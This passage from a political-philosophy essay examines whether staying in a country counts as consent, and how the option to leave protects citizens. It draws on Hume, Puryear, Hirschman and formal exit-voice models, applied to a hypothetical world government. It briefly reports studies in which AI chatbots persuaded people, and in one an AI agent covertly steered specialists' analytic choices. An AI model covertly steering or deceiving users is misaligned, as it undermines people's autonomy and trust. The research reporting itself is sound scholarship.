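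Money and language still limit who can leave, and so do other governments' entry rules. The International Organization for Migration's *World Migration Report 2026* finds that legal routes are widening more for people in richer countries and remain narrow for people in poorer ones. The United States, the destination that would-be migrants name most often, fully or partly barred nationals of 39 countries as of September 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Guide to Trump’s Travel Ban and Visa Pause, by Country*.

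In January 2026 the United States had also stopped issuing immigrant visas to nationals of 75 countries. A federal judge struck down that pause in August, but *Court ruling fails to end wait for thousands of immigrants stuck abroad* (Martínez-Beltrán, 2026) reported in late October that applicants were still stuck. Officials estimated that about 43,000 applications carried a refusal note linked to the pause, according to *U.S. Appeals Court Keeps 75-Country Visa Pause Vacated* (EconoTimes, 2026).

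Visiting another country is easier than settling there. Business Today's *Schengen visa data 2025* (2026) reports that consulates of the countries in Europe's Schengen area received nearly 12 million applications for short-stay visas in 2025 and issued over 10 million visas. But a short-stay visa doesn't let a person settle under another country's government.

In Hume's examples, people cannot leave because they are poor or because their own prince forbids it. A would-be emigrant today may have the fare and her government's permission, but no other government will admit her. Hume's examples omit this obstacle. It would be odd to treat her staying as agreement with her own government when it depends so much on decisions made abroad.

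### What the law allows

The right to leave has the same gap. Amnesty International's *Freedom of movement under international law* says that people have a right to leave any country, including their own, and to enter their own. The Refugee Law Reader traces the right to leave to Article 13 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) and Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966). The covenant lets states restrict departure only on limited grounds, such as national security, so a general ban on leaving to keep up the population, which Hume thought just, would now be very hard to defend. But Article 12 gives nobody a right to enter a country other than their own, and the Refugee Law Reader lists the conflict between leaving and being admitted among the subject's main debates.

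People who do leave may find, like the settlers, that their old state still claims them. The United States taxes its citizens wherever they live, including some who acquired citizenship at birth and have few other ties to the country. To renounce it, they normally have to attend two interviews and take an oath in person before an American official abroad. The State Department's *Schedule of Fees for Consular Services* (2026) cut the fee from $2,350 to $450, effective 13 April 2026. Of the 910 public comments on the proposal, 880 complained about worldwide taxation or the cost of complying with it. In addition, 226 commenters said that people who were citizens by birth but lived abroad without meaningful ties should not have to pay at all.

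The oath must be taken abroad, so the peasant would have to travel before he could renounce his citizenship. The State Department requires people to appear in person partly to check that they understand the consequences and are acting voluntarily and intentionally. Simmons sets similar conditions for consent, but no official checks whether the people who are supposed to have consented by staying meet them.

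Many countries also refuse to let people renounce one citizenship unless they have or acquire another. Article 7 of the 1961 Convention on the Reduction of Statelessness requires this of states that have joined the convention and permit renunciation, except where it would conflict with the rights to leave a country and to seek asylum. (The United States has not joined.) The rule protects people, because someone with no nationality may have no country obliged to admit her or issue her a passport.

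It also means that a person can generally give up membership of one state only by belonging to another. Under a worldwide state with a single citizenship, this rule would keep everyone in. Ruth would need a second nationality before she could renounce the first, and nobody could offer her one. If her rulers waived the rule and she renounced her citizenship, she would still live in the same place under the same power, but without whatever rights it reserved for its citizens.

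## Can people who cannot leave still stay willingly?

Hume assumed that a man who can't get off a ship doesn't freely stay on it. Stephen Puryear thinks this depends on a controversial view of freedom. His *Consent by Residence* (2019) is probably the strongest recent defence of residence theory. He claims that most adults in liberal democracies have consented to their state's lawful actions just by living there. Earlier defenders, such as Harry Beran, thought states would have to reform before they could claim such consent. Puryear also treats staying as a kind of promise, which gives the state authority and obliges the resident to obey.

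Puryear is writing about existing democracies, and a single worldwide power is still hypothetical as of December 2026. But his argument about freedom doesn't depend on anyone being able to leave, so if it is sound, it should apply to Ruth too.

Critics of residence theory, such as Simmons, usually say that consent must be intentional, informed and voluntary. Puryear calls these the intention, knowledge and liberty conditions. The knowledge condition requires a person to know that she is consenting and roughly to what. Puryear rejects the intention condition, weakens the knowledge condition, and argues that most residents of liberal democracies satisfy the liberty condition.

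### The port terminal and the party

On a visit to Barbados, Puryear saw a sign outside the port terminal saying that anyone who entered was deemed to consent to screening or inspection. He read it, understood it and walked in because he wanted to reach the streets of Bridgetown, not because he wanted to be searched. If officers had stopped him, he could hardly have complained that he never intended to consent. He would have had a good complaint if there had been no sign, or if somebody had forced him through the door. He concludes that knowledge and liberty matter to consent, but intention doesn't.

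The case resembles Raz's visitor to the park, but Puryear also uses it against a later version of Simmons's view. By 2010 Simmons held that a person need only intend to *communicate* consent. On this view, a suspect who tells the police they may search his house has consented even if he plans to turn them away at the door. Puryear agrees about the suspect, but replies that the traveller in Barbados has consented without trying to communicate anything.

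A critic might make the weaker claim that a person must at least intend to do the thing that counts as consenting. Many people stay in the country they grew up in without ever deciding to. Puryear answers by adapting an example from the philosopher Michael Huemer. A party host announces that guests may stay as late as they like, but that anyone still there after ten agrees to pay towards the cleaning. One guest hears this but loses track of the time, and at half past ten she protests that she had meant to leave before ten. Puryear thinks she has to pay. In his view, people who consent by doing something must intend to do it, but people who consent by *not* doing something needn't intend the omission. He classes staying in a country as an omission.

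Some accounts of tacit consent drop the requirement that consent be intentional, but *Tacit Consent Without Political Obligation* (2010) keeps it. The paper traces tacit consent to the Roman law notion of a tacit declaration of will, and finds the attempt to base political obligation on tacit consent indefensible.

Puryear's two examples seem to show that a person can consent without aiming to. But the port authority runs the terminal and the host owns the house, so each may set conditions for being there. If another guest had announced the cleaning charge, nobody would owe him anything for staying past ten, and he would be in the same position as Brilmayer's window washer. Residence theory is supposed to establish, among other things, that a state has the kind of authority over its territory that a host has over a house, but the examples depend on assuming this.

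### What residents should have known

Puryear thinks it is enough that people should have realised they consent by staying, and he doesn't claim that most of them do realise it. Simmons accepts a similar standard in at least one case, that of a man who orders food in a restaurant without understanding that he is expected to pay. Simmons thinks the man still owes the money if his ignorance is inexcusable.

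Beran had applied the idea to states in 1977. He claimed that adults in countries with universal education know three things:

1. By remaining in a state's territory when they come of age, they accept full membership of the state.
2. Anyone who accepts membership of an association with rules, without coercion or deception, takes on an obligation to obey the rules.
3. The state is an association with rules.

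So by remaining without being coerced or deceived, they take on an obligation to obey. Some people never put the three claims together, but Beran thought this might be negligent, since they ought to consider what their new status and rights as adults involve.

Simmons replied that Beran only asserts that ordinary people know these things. They don't treat coming of age as a sharp break at which they joined something, and Simmons finds it ridiculous to call them negligent for not noticing.

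Puryear thinks nearly everyone knows the second and third claims, but he concedes that Simmons has a point about the first, so he argues from foreign travel instead. Educated adults understand that when they travel abroad they submit to the authority of the government there, and that pleading ignorance or saying they are only visiting won't excuse them. It is a small step from "by willingly entering I consent" to "by willingly remaining I consent", and he says it would be irrational to accept one without the other.

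Many travellers never hold the belief that Puryear's small step starts from, because knowing that they are subject to a law isn't the same as knowing that they have agreed to it. A tourist who expects a fine for speeding in France believes that French police enforce French law against everybody. He can believe this and also think that French law has no moral claim on him, or, like Hume's subjects, that it binds him whether he agrees to it or not.

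Ruth's rulers could get round this by having their AI systems explain to each adult, in her own language, that staying counts as consenting. But Puryear says that residents should also know that they could refrain from consenting only by leaving. The rulers would therefore have to tell Ruth that leaving is the only way to refuse and that there is nowhere to go. If she understood this, she would know that she can't refuse.

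### The man in the locked room

Critics have usually thought the liberty condition was the weakest part of residence theory. Puryear objects that Hume's argument about the peasant assumes a person acts freely only if she could have acted otherwise. He says most philosophers deny this assumption, and he offers his defence only to people willing to deny it.

Puryear's main example comes from Locke's work on the human mind rather than his political writing. In *An Essay*, Book II, Chapter XXI, Locke imagines that somebody carries a sleeping man into a room and locks him in with a person he has longed to see and talk to. The man wakes, is glad to be there, and prefers staying to going. Locke thinks nobody will doubt that he stays voluntarily. Puryear mentions a variant modelled on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's thought experiments, in which the door is unlocked but someone stands ready to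 lock it if the man tries to leave. He never tries, and it is hard to see how a bystander who does nothing could make his stay any less willing.

Simmons himself allows that a woman whose exits someone has secretly blocked may freely choose to spend the evening at home. Ruth, by contrast, knows that her exits are blocked. This difference may not matter, because Locke says that even a paralysed man sits still voluntarily as long as he prefers sitting to moving, and such a man presumably knows he is paralysed.

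Puryear concludes that people stay voluntarily if and only if they want to stay. He borrows a distinction from the political philosopher Michael Otsuka to explain what wanting to stay means. Someone who climbs a tree to escape a flood chooses the tree, but only because drowning is worse, so she acts under duress. People who find the place they are in "positively attractive in absolute terms" aren't under duress, however bad the alternatives may be. Puryear thinks most Americans are like this, whether from national loyalty, attachment to people and places, or "even just inertia".

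Puryear guesses that fewer than ten per cent of Americans would rather leave and can't, and he grants that these people don't consent by staying. The guess may be low for some democracies, since about a fifth of adults in the European Union told Gallup that they would like to move abroad. That still leaves a large majority who don't want to leave. Puryear, like Beran, doesn't think a consent theory has to cover everyone.

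Suppose Ruth likes her city and her work, lives two streets from her sister, and wouldn't move even if a second country opened tomorrow. Her neighbour would leave that day. On Puryear's account, Ruth stays voluntarily and her neighbour doesn't. This seems right, and it corrects Hume, because it shows that people don't all stay against their will just because nobody can leave.

But Locke adds that the man in the room is "not at liberty not to stay". Locke defines liberty as the power to do a thing or not do it, as one prefers. He treats "involuntary" as the opposite of "voluntary", so an act can be both voluntary and unavoidable. The man therefore stays willingly without being free to go. Puryear says in a footnote that he will treat "free" and "voluntary" as equivalent here. This matters a good deal, because Hume had asked whether the peasant has a "free choice" to leave, and nothing in Locke's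 example suggests that he has. The remaining question is whether consent requires only willingness, or also the power to refuse.

Suppose the room has a notice on the wall: anyone still here at noon agrees to pay the owner a hundred pounds. The man reads it, shrugs and goes back to his conversation. At noon he is there knowingly and, by Puryear's test, voluntarily. Yet it would be very odd to say he owes the money, because he had no way to decline. The traveller could have stayed out of the terminal, and the guest could have gone home at five to ten. In explaining why the guest must pay, Puryear even mentions that nobody stopped her from leaving.

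A defender might answer, correctly, that people can consent to things they couldn't have prevented. Suppose a patient signs a consent form, unaware that her surgeon would have forged the signature if she hadn't. She has surely consented. But she could have withheld her own signature, as a reluctant patient would have done, whereas in the locked room a man who accepts the notice and a man who rejects it both sit there until noon. So the example shows how Ruth could consent to a power she can't escape, by saying yes to it when she could safely say no, but it doesn't show that she consents by staying.

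### When someone has removed the other options

Simmons's mature objection is narrower than Hume's. He accepts that a person with no alternatives may freely agree to something. But he says that consent typically doesn't bind people who give it *only* because they have no alternatives, especially when others have removed the alternatives in order to get it. He adds that a state which makes people choose between consenting and emigrating exploits the vulnerability of those who happen to be inside its borders.

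Puryear agrees that anyone who stays only because she can't leave stays involuntarily. In his example of exploitation, a rescuer offers to save a woman in mortal danger if she joins his criminal enterprise. If she accepts to save her life, she arguably doesn't act voluntarily, and we might not hold her responsible for the crimes. But he thinks this is because she is made to do something she doesn't want to do. A man who would have entered the room of his own accord, and stayed even with the door open, isn't being exploited.

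It therefore matters somewhat how Ruth lost her options. If her rulers conquered the last independent states so that nobody could refuse their rule, Simmons's objection applies fully to everyone who would rather be elsewhere. If the last states merged to end a war, perhaps nobody removed those options in order to compel consent. Even then, her neighbour wouldn't have consented, since he stays only because he has nowhere else to go.

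The contented Ruth is a harder case. Puryear's reply seems to show that she isn't being exploited, but he needs to show that she has authorised something. The man's enjoyment doesn't give whoever locked him in a right to keep him there, and Puryear accepts that if the man changes his mind, he is from then on staying against his will. By the same reasoning, unless Ruth's earlier contentment somehow bound her for the future, her rulers' authority would lapse when she became unhappy enough to want to leave, which is about when they would most need it. Someone in an ordinary state could at least try to leave at that point, but Ruth would remain under rulers who, by Puryear's own standard, no longer had her consent.

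Otsuka doesn't draw Puryear's conclusion from the tree. Bertram (2003), in *Libertarianism without inequality (5)*, describes Otsuka's basic claim as being that staying shows consent when people have a good enough range of places to go. Otsuka replied underneath that actual states systematically violate people's stringent right not to be subject to political authority without their consent. He compared it to the even more stringent right to keep one's kidney, which could still give way if taking the kidney were the only way to stop a disease from killing millions. Bertram notes that Otsuka already allows supranational bodies some authority, out of practical necessity, to settle disputes between political communities. A worldwide power might use the same excuse, but it would then be claiming that it didn't need Ruth's consent.

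### Wanting to stay and accepting the rulers

Puryear explicitly claims only that most residents willingly *remain*, not that they willingly accept the state's authority. On his theory, a woman who loves Portugal and despises its government consents to that government by living there. This is somewhat plausible while there are other countries, because she knows that the government comes with the place. If she could move to Spain and doesn't, she has in a sense chosen the two together.

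Ruth has no alternative to weigh the package against. Her package is also much bigger, because she could escape a power that ruled everywhere only by dying, and most people find being alive attractive in absolute terms. Nearly everyone would therefore remain voluntarily under nearly any worldwide government, including a cruel one, as long as their lives were worth living. Puryear could exclude cruel governments, since he defends only the lawful actions of liberal democracies. But then a ruler's authority would depend on the quality of the government, and people's staying would add very little.

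He might prefer to ask whether Ruth would move to another country if one existed. He suspects that most Americans would turn down even a libertarian paradise. But Ruth's answer would depend heavily on which country she was asked to imagine, and it would describe a hypothetical choice rather than one she had made.

### Wants that the rulers produced

Puryear makes an exception for manipulated wants. If the man's captors had brainwashed him into wanting to stay in the room, he wouldn't be staying voluntarily, even if he insisted that he was. Simmons describes a similar case, a political prisoner who comes to feel obligated in just the ways his tormentors demanded. For Puryear, such manipulation bypasses or overrides a person's reason and leaves her insufficiently sensitive to relevant reasons. If she has been conditioned to no longer see her government's oppressiveness as a reason to flee,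 she isn't staying voluntarily. Teaching children to sing the national anthem doesn't impair their reason to that degree.

The exception matters a great deal to a theory that makes freedom depend on what people want rather than on what they could do. Moore (2024), in *Compatibilism, Manipulation, and the Hard‑Line Reply*, calls manipulation the most powerful contemporary objection to compatibilism, the view that people can have free will even if everything they do is determined. Rulers who governed through AI would have new ways to influence what people want.

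*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released in June 2026) tested how well AI systems can change minds in nearly 19,000 text conversations. On British policy questions, AI systems moved people 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters had picked the issues and researched them in advance. The advantage seems to come from the number of factual claims an AI system can make. When limited to human speed and message length, AI systems only tied with coached debaters. Inaccurate claims persuaded about as well as accurate ones, and people could barely tell them apart. Among people surveyed again five to ten months later, the persuasive effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9.

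Covert persuasion had much less effect than open persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots, one of which quietly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks with that chatbot shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation shifted it by 21. They conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through an open attempt at persuasion.

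Hidden influence can be stronger when people hand over part of the work. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists analyse data with an AI agent. At each decision, the agent secretly favoured one of two defensible options, chosen by coin flip. The specialists chose the favoured option in 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with 50% expected by chance, and more than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. These were technical judgements, and people may hold their political loyalties more firmly.

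None of these experiments tested whether people can be made to want to live where they do, and the longest attempt at persuasion lasted eight weeks. Their results give little support to the idea that a chatbot could quietly persuade an unhappy population to be content. But Ruth's rulers could make open persuasion compulsory, repeat it for decades and switch off whatever contradicted it. They would also have no reason to warn anyone. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that chatbots were less persuasive on all 60 policy issues tested when people first saw a card disclosing the chatbot's purpose and exact instructions.

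Puryear's exception may not cover all of this. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A stream of false claims is manipulation by that standard but might not be by Puryear's, because a person who has been lied to can still respond sensibly to what she has been told. If Ruth's schools taught her that life under the old independent states was a continual famine, she would be reasoning perfectly well when she decided that she was glad to live now. Puryear should probably add deception to his exception, because otherwise rulers could make their subjects' residence voluntary by lying to them.

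### What staying is evidence of

Puryear introduces residence theory with the thought that people who didn't agree with the state's actions would have left. This treats staying as evidence of agreement, and an invented example shows how much that evidence depends on whether people can leave. Of 1,000 people, 500 approve of their government and 500 don't. An observer who knows only this should think any one of them is 50% likely to approve. The table shows what the observer should think after learning that a person has stayed.

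| Who leaves | Approvers who stay | Disapprovers who stay | Chance that someone who stays approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of approvers, 30% of disapprovers | 495 | 350 | about 59% |
| 1% of approvers, 2% of disapprovers (no more can) | 495 | 490 | about 50.3% |
| Nobody (nobody can) | 500 | 500 | 50% |

Even in the first row, where leaving is fairly easy, staying raises the probability by only nine points, because most of the people who disapprove stay anyway. Leaving is much more informative, since 150 of the 155 people who go disapprove, or about 97%. The second row is probably closer to the present world, where few people live abroad. In the third row, as in the earlier calculation, the observer learns nothing from people staying and has no departures to learn from.

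The observer could ask Ruth. If she could answer safely, her answer might make the observer 99% sure that she approves, but her approval still wouldn't authorise anyone to do anything.

The table therefore counts against Davis, who treats residence as grounds for presuming that a person has consented. It counts less against Puryear, because on his view staying is itself the act of consenting, not evidence of consent given elsewhere. Staying is then like signing a contract, which binds the signer even if the signature is poor evidence of how they feel. But people can decline to sign a contract, so Puryear would have to explain how staying could work like a signature in a world where everyone has signed just by being alive.

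## What does the chance to leave do for those who stay?

Ruth likes her city and wouldn't move even if a second country opened tomorrow, but she can still lose something by living under a power that no one can leave. Rulers sometimes treat contented people well because other people might leave. A landlord who repairs the roof for fear of losing his tenants also protects the tenant who would never have moved. If nobody can leave, that protection disappears, whether or not staying ever counted as consent.

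Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) gives the best-known account of this. It grew out of a puzzle he had met in Nigeria, where the railways were losing traffic to lorries. They were losing even groundnuts that had to travel some 800 miles to the ports, a long haul that ought to suit a railway. The competition didn't force the railways to improve, though an economist would expect it to.

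Hirschman's explanation was that exit failed because the managers could cover their losses from the public treasury, so losing customers barely hurt them. Voice failed too, because the customers who cared most about bad service, and would have protested most, were the first to switch to lorries.

Loyalty, an attachment that makes people slower to leave, can help by keeping some of the demanding customers around long enough to complain. But Hirschman also thought that complaints carry more weight when the person complaining could leave. Exit therefore weakens voice by drawing away people who would speak, but also strengthens it by letting those who do speak threaten to leave. Most of the later disagreement is about when each effect is stronger.

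The political philosopher Brian Barry soon pointed out that Hirschman had treated two choices as one. As Clark, Golder and Golder (2017) recount in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, Barry thought that people decide whether to leave and, if they stay, whether to speak or keep quiet. A person who can't leave therefore won't necessarily speak up, and may suffer in silence.

### Rulers who can lose their subjects

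Hirschman's book was mostly about firms and organisations, but he turned to governments in *Exit, Voice, and the State* (1978), an essay reprinted in *The Essential Hirschman*. The essay begins with societies that had no state. Among the Nambikuara of central Brazil, families left a chief who demanded too much, kept too many women or failed to find food in hard times, and joined a band they thought better run. The Mbuti of the central African rain forest moved camp every month and used the moves to separate people who had quarrelled. These bands kept splitting before anyone could turn one into a state.

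This is close to the freedom Locke described, to leave and found a new commonwealth on empty land. But Hirschman warns that empty land doesn't guarantee that freedom. Where lords already had power over labourers, scholars have plausibly blamed abundant land for slavery, since lords have a reason to use force to keep workers who could easily leave. Hirschman also thinks that people who settle quarrels by leaving have less use for politics. And these societies eventually couldn't hold out against the centralised states that developed elsewhere, whose people couldn't leave so easily.

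By the eighteenth century European states had largely stopped regions from breaking away, but merchants had found another way out, because money, unlike land, can be moved. Montesquieu praised the bill of exchange, a written order to pay that let traders send wealth abroad without a trace. He argued that it made sudden seizures by the prince useless and so forced him to govern more wisely. Adam Smith observed that an owner of capital "is properly a citizen of the world" and would move that capital abroad to escape a prying or heavy tax. Hume, who had described the peasant too poor to leave, was much less pleased that holders of the public debt could enjoy their income anywhere in the world.

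Hirschman thinks capital flight, once a check on rulers, later became an obstacle to reform. The option to leave protects the privileges of those who have it as well as their rights. Owners move their capital abroad when a tyrant threatens to seize it, but also when an elected government proposes to tax the rich or share the gains of growth more widely.

He expects owners of capital in the largest and most powerful countries to turn to voice instead, because they feel they have nowhere else to go. They will campaign, defend capitalism in public and make concessions where reform is plainly needed. Under a single worldwide power, which is still hypothetical as of December 2026, every owner would be in this position. Such a power could tax fortunes that no government can reach today, but it could also seize them, and Montesquieu's trader would have no foreign city to send his money to.

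When people rather than money leave, the effects on those who stay are mixed. Many anarchists, socialists and reformers were among the Europeans who emigrated to America in the nineteenth century. A study of Italy in the decade before the First World War found that places with more emigration had a lower socialist vote. Yet many of the countries losing people were also giving more citizens the vote. Hirschman suggests the two may be connected, because rulers felt safer opening up the political system once some of the angriest people had gone. He offers this as a conjecture, and says in a note that he found no similar speculation in a volume of studies on European migration to the United States.

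Governments have reacted to mass departure in different ways. Between 1956 and 1961, about 15 of every 1,000 people in Ireland left each year, the highest rate in a century. In 1958 the country adopted a plan to develop its economy and give people a reason to stay. East Germany, which was losing people to West Germany at the same time, built the Berlin Wall in 1961. Irish emigration fell in the 1960s, though Hirschman leaves open how much of the fall was due to the plan and how much to a weaker British economy with fewer jobs.

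### The few who might move

Ruth would not have left, but she may still have reason to miss the chance to leave, because it can protect people who stay. The economist James Buchanan makes this argument about federations in *Federalism and Individual Sovereignty* (1996). People in a federation can move between provinces that tax and regulate them differently. A provincial government that exploits its citizens will lose some of them, so even people who would never think of moving gain protection from the few who might.

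In an invented example, a province has 1,000 taxpayers who each pay 100, and it considers raising the tax to 110. If 91 of them would leave, the other 909 would pay 99,990 in total, slightly less than the 100,000 the province collects now. The province therefore has no financial reason to raise the tax, and the 909 avoid the increase because the other 91 could leave.

The protection depends on the government treating everyone alike. If it could tell who would leave, it could charge those 91 people 100 and everyone else 110, losing nobody and collecting an extra 9,090. Governments already do something like this when they tax mobile capital lightly and wages heavily. A ruler whose AI systems predicted each person's willingness to leave could do it person by person, and contented people like Ruth would pay the most.

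Buchanan adds that even people who can't leave can benefit from other governments, because they can see that things are done differently elsewhere. He calls this "virtual exit", and thinks that seeing Western life mattered in the Central and Eastern European revolutions of 1989 to 1991, apart from emigration. He asks readers to imagine how much safer the communist governments would have been if all of Europe had been communist. Ruth wouldn't have this comparison either. She could read about the old independent states, but only as history, and her rulers might control what she read.

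### East Germany before and after 1989

Exit and voice are easiest to observe together in East Germany, which Hirschman revisited in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* (1993). For about forty years, exit seemed to weaken voice there, but in 1989 both grew at the same time and brought down the government.

Leaving had always been more attractive for East Germans than for Poles or Hungarians. West Germany automatically gave them citizenship, and they could keep their language and much of their way of life. Even after the Wall went up, emigration to the West never fell below 10,000 people a year, according to Hirschman's figures, cited in Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* (2006). Some left with permission and others risked being shot. The government also pushed some of its loudest critics to leave, so it lost a few citizens but got rid of people who might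 have led an opposition.

But East Germans also had other reasons to stay quiet. Soviet forces had crushed an uprising in 1953, and East Germany had nothing like Poland's Catholic Church to shelter dissidents. The uprising is also some evidence against the idea that an open exit reduces protest, because people could still cross into West Berlin at the time.

In 1989 Hungary opened its border with Austria, and tens of thousands of East Germans left that way. Many others stayed and protested. In Leipzig, some demonstrators chanted "We want out" and others "We're staying here". Activists told Hirschman in 1992 that "We're staying here" had meant, among other things, that they were staying although they didn't like it, and that the government wouldn't get rid of them. Under residence theory, their staying would count as consent, even though they stayed in order to object.

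On 16 October, 120,000 people demonstrated. The biggest protests came immediately before each key decision of the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, according to *The Pow-Devolving Potential of Nonviolent Struggle*. That timing suggests the protests influenced the decisions, though the Politburo was also watching its population leave. The Wall opened on 9 November. On 7 December the government met the opposition at a "Central Round Table", and they soon agreed on free elections.

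Exit set off voice after holding it back for so long partly because protest had become safer. The Soviet Union had let Poland and Hungary reform without sending troops, and its leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, publicly supported reform. The exodus also made the government look weaker than people had thought, since it couldn't stop its citizens from leaving through Hungary. And seeing so many people go showed those who remained that their neighbours were unhappy too, which is the kind of knowledge Hume's usurper had kept from people to stay in power.

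Gehlbach reports that Steven Pfaff and Hyojoung Kim compared East German towns and counties and found that protest rose with emigration where few people were leaving, but fell with it where many were. A few departures encouraged the people who remained, but a great many left too few of them to organise anything. Pfaff later wrote a book on the subject, *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany* (2006). Its publisher recalls that the collapse surprised many specialists, who had mistaken the country's quiet for stability.

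Under a single worldwide power, there would be no country like Hungary to escape through, so people would have to learn of their rulers' weakness and their neighbours' discontent in some other way, perhaps from a strike that the authorities failed to break.

### A model of leaving and organising

Gehlbach, a political scientist, turned Hirschman's ideas into a mathematical model, which helps separate the effects of exit that occurred together in East Germany. A ruler sets a policy that gives citizens *x* and the ruler 1 − *x*, where *x* lies between 0 and 1. If the citizens leave, they get *qC* and the ruler gets *qL*. The sum of *qC* and *qL* is less than 1, so something is lost when citizens leave, and there is always a policy that both sides would prefer to departure.

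If the citizens haven't organised, the ruler makes them a final offer. He gives them just enough to keep them from going, which is *qC*. If they have organised, the two sides bargain over what they would lose by parting, which is 1 − *qC* − *qL*. Gehlbach assumes that they split this equally, so the citizens get what leaving would give them plus half of it:

*qC* + (1 − *qC* − *qL*)/2 = (1 + *qC* − *qL*)/2

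The burden of organising, *w*, includes the time it takes and the risk of punishment. Citizens gain (1 − *qC* − *qL*)/2 from organising, so they organise only if *w* is below that amount.

When nobody can leave their rulers' territory, "leaving" can be read as refusing to cooperate. Ruth and others could stop working, paying taxes, serving in the police or obeying instructions. On this reading, *qC* is how well people would live while they refused, and *qL* is how well the ruler would manage without them. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

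| Case | *qC* | *qL* | Citizens get if unorganised | Citizens get if organised | They organise if *w* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can leave, and the ruler needs them | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Exit is closed, and the ruler needs them | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Exit is closed, and the ruler hardly needs them | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Closing the exit doubles the cost people will bear to organise, from 0.2 to 0.4. Like the customer who has no lorry to switch to, they have more reason to speak up because silence now gets them nothing.

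Closing the exit can lead people to organise, but it doesn't make them better off. Suppose that organising takes 0.3 away from what people gain. While they can leave, they get 0.4 without organising. Once the exit is closed, they organise and win 0.4 from the ruler, but are left with only 0.1. They protest more in the second case and live worse, so the amount of protest in a country is a poor guide to how much influence its people have.

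The ruler in this example gains nothing from closing the exit either. He kept 0.6 when his citizens could leave and stayed quiet, and he keeps 0.6 when they can't leave and organise. But if he could also raise the cost of organising above 0.4, they would give up and he would keep everything. Gehlbach concludes that rulers whose interests conflict with their citizens' always have a reason to suppress voice, while closing the exit may or may not help them, because it lets them offer less but makes people more likely to organise. Some dictators have therefore let people emigrate while cracking down on dissent at home. A worldwide ruler couldn't use emigration to relieve discontent, and would have all the more reason to make organising harder.

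In the last row the citizens are just as stuck as in the row above, but they have much less reason to organise, since the most they could win is 0.05. A ruler who would keep 0.9 without them has little to fear from a strike. In Russia in the 1990s, for example, many workers quietly put up with months of unpaid wages. Gehlbach notes that the arrears were concentrated among employers who dominated the local labour market and had little to fear from workers leaving. These workers had little reason to start bargaining because they could expect to gain little from it.

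A ruler's independence from his people also weakens their bargaining power where they can still leave. Suppose they could get 0.4 by leaving, and the ruler would keep 0.9 without them. To persuade them to stay, he would have to give them 0.4, which would leave him with 0.6, so he would let them go. They could still leave, but threatening to do so would no longer get them the 0.4 it used to get from him.

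Ruth's position therefore depends on both whether anyone can leave and how much her rulers need people. Past rulers needed soldiers, clerks and taxpayers. A worldwide ruler who still needed them would be in the second row, while one whose AI systems did most of the work and policing would be close to the third.

The model also divides Hirschman's idea of loyalty into a kind that makes leaving more painful and a kind that makes people more willing to fight for change. Suppose that if people left, they would get 0.4 and the ruler 0.2, and that organising costs 0.25, which is slightly too much to be worthwhile. If love of country makes leaving worth only 0.2 to them, they will organise, but after subtracting that cost they end up with 0.25 instead of 0.4, because the ruler takes advantage of their attachment. If their loyalty instead cuts the cost of organising to 0.1, they end up with 0.5.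 Ruth's affection for her city would help her in bargaining only if it made her more willing to fight for change.

### Does voice need a threat behind it?

Clark and his colleagues, also political scientists, reach a harsher conclusion. In their model, a government has just taken something worth 1 from a citizen, perhaps by raising a tax. She can leave, put up with the loss, or protest. If she protests, the government either gives the benefit back or ignores her. If it ignores her, she decides again whether to leave.

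Suppose that leaving is worth 0.3 to her, that protesting leaves her 0.2 worse off, and that her continued cooperation is worth 1.5 to the government. If the government ignored her protest, she would leave, because 0.3 is better than nothing. It would keep the 1 it took but lose the 1.5, so it returns the 1, and she ends up with 0.8. Now suppose that leaving is worth nothing to her. If the government ignores her, she will stay anyway, and it will keep both the money and her cooperation. Protesting would only leave her 0.2 worse off, so she says nothing. These numbers are invented too, but the result is general. The government gives way only if the citizen can credibly threaten to leave *and* it needs her more than it needs what it took.

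Clark and colleagues define exit as anything that denies the government a person's loyalty, including voting for someone else, working less and moving money. By this definition, Ruth might have some exit even in a world with no borders to cross, but only if refusing to cooperate left her better off than giving in.

They point out that people may keep quiet because they are satisfied or because they expect nobody to listen. A government may depend heavily on citizens who never protest and still ignore them because they can't leave. The most powerful people may also be quiet, because a government that fears losing them won't cross them. The Wallenberg family reportedly controlled 40 per cent of the Swedish stock market in the late 1990s, and its motto was *Esse non videri*, "to be, not to be seen". If a Wallenberg and Ruth were both silent, an observer couldn't tell from their silence which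 of them had power.

The two models give different results when citizens cannot leave but the ruler needs them. In Gehlbach's model, citizens can win 0.4 by organising, because cooperation stops if the two sides fail to agree, leaving the ruler with 0.2. In Clark and colleagues' model, they can win nothing, because citizens who gain nothing by leaving go back to obeying if the ruler refuses them, so the ruler loses nothing by refusing.

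Ruth's influence would therefore depend on whether she and her neighbours could keep up a refusal that hurt them. A strike may be credible for a week but not for a year. People with savings, gardens or friends who would feed them could hold out longer than people whose rulers could cut off their food house by house. A worldwide government that still needed its people would have an interest in making sure that none of them could survive without it.

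A reply published in 2022 objects that both models either set aside the most important problem about voice, how people come to organise at all, or assume that people have already solved it. The reply argues that having no way out helps people solve it. If a dictator raises the price of water fivefold, for example, nobody can do without water or get it more cheaply by acting alone, so a few people protest, others see that they have company, and the protest spreads. People who stay in one place for years also build friendships and associations that make it easier to act together.

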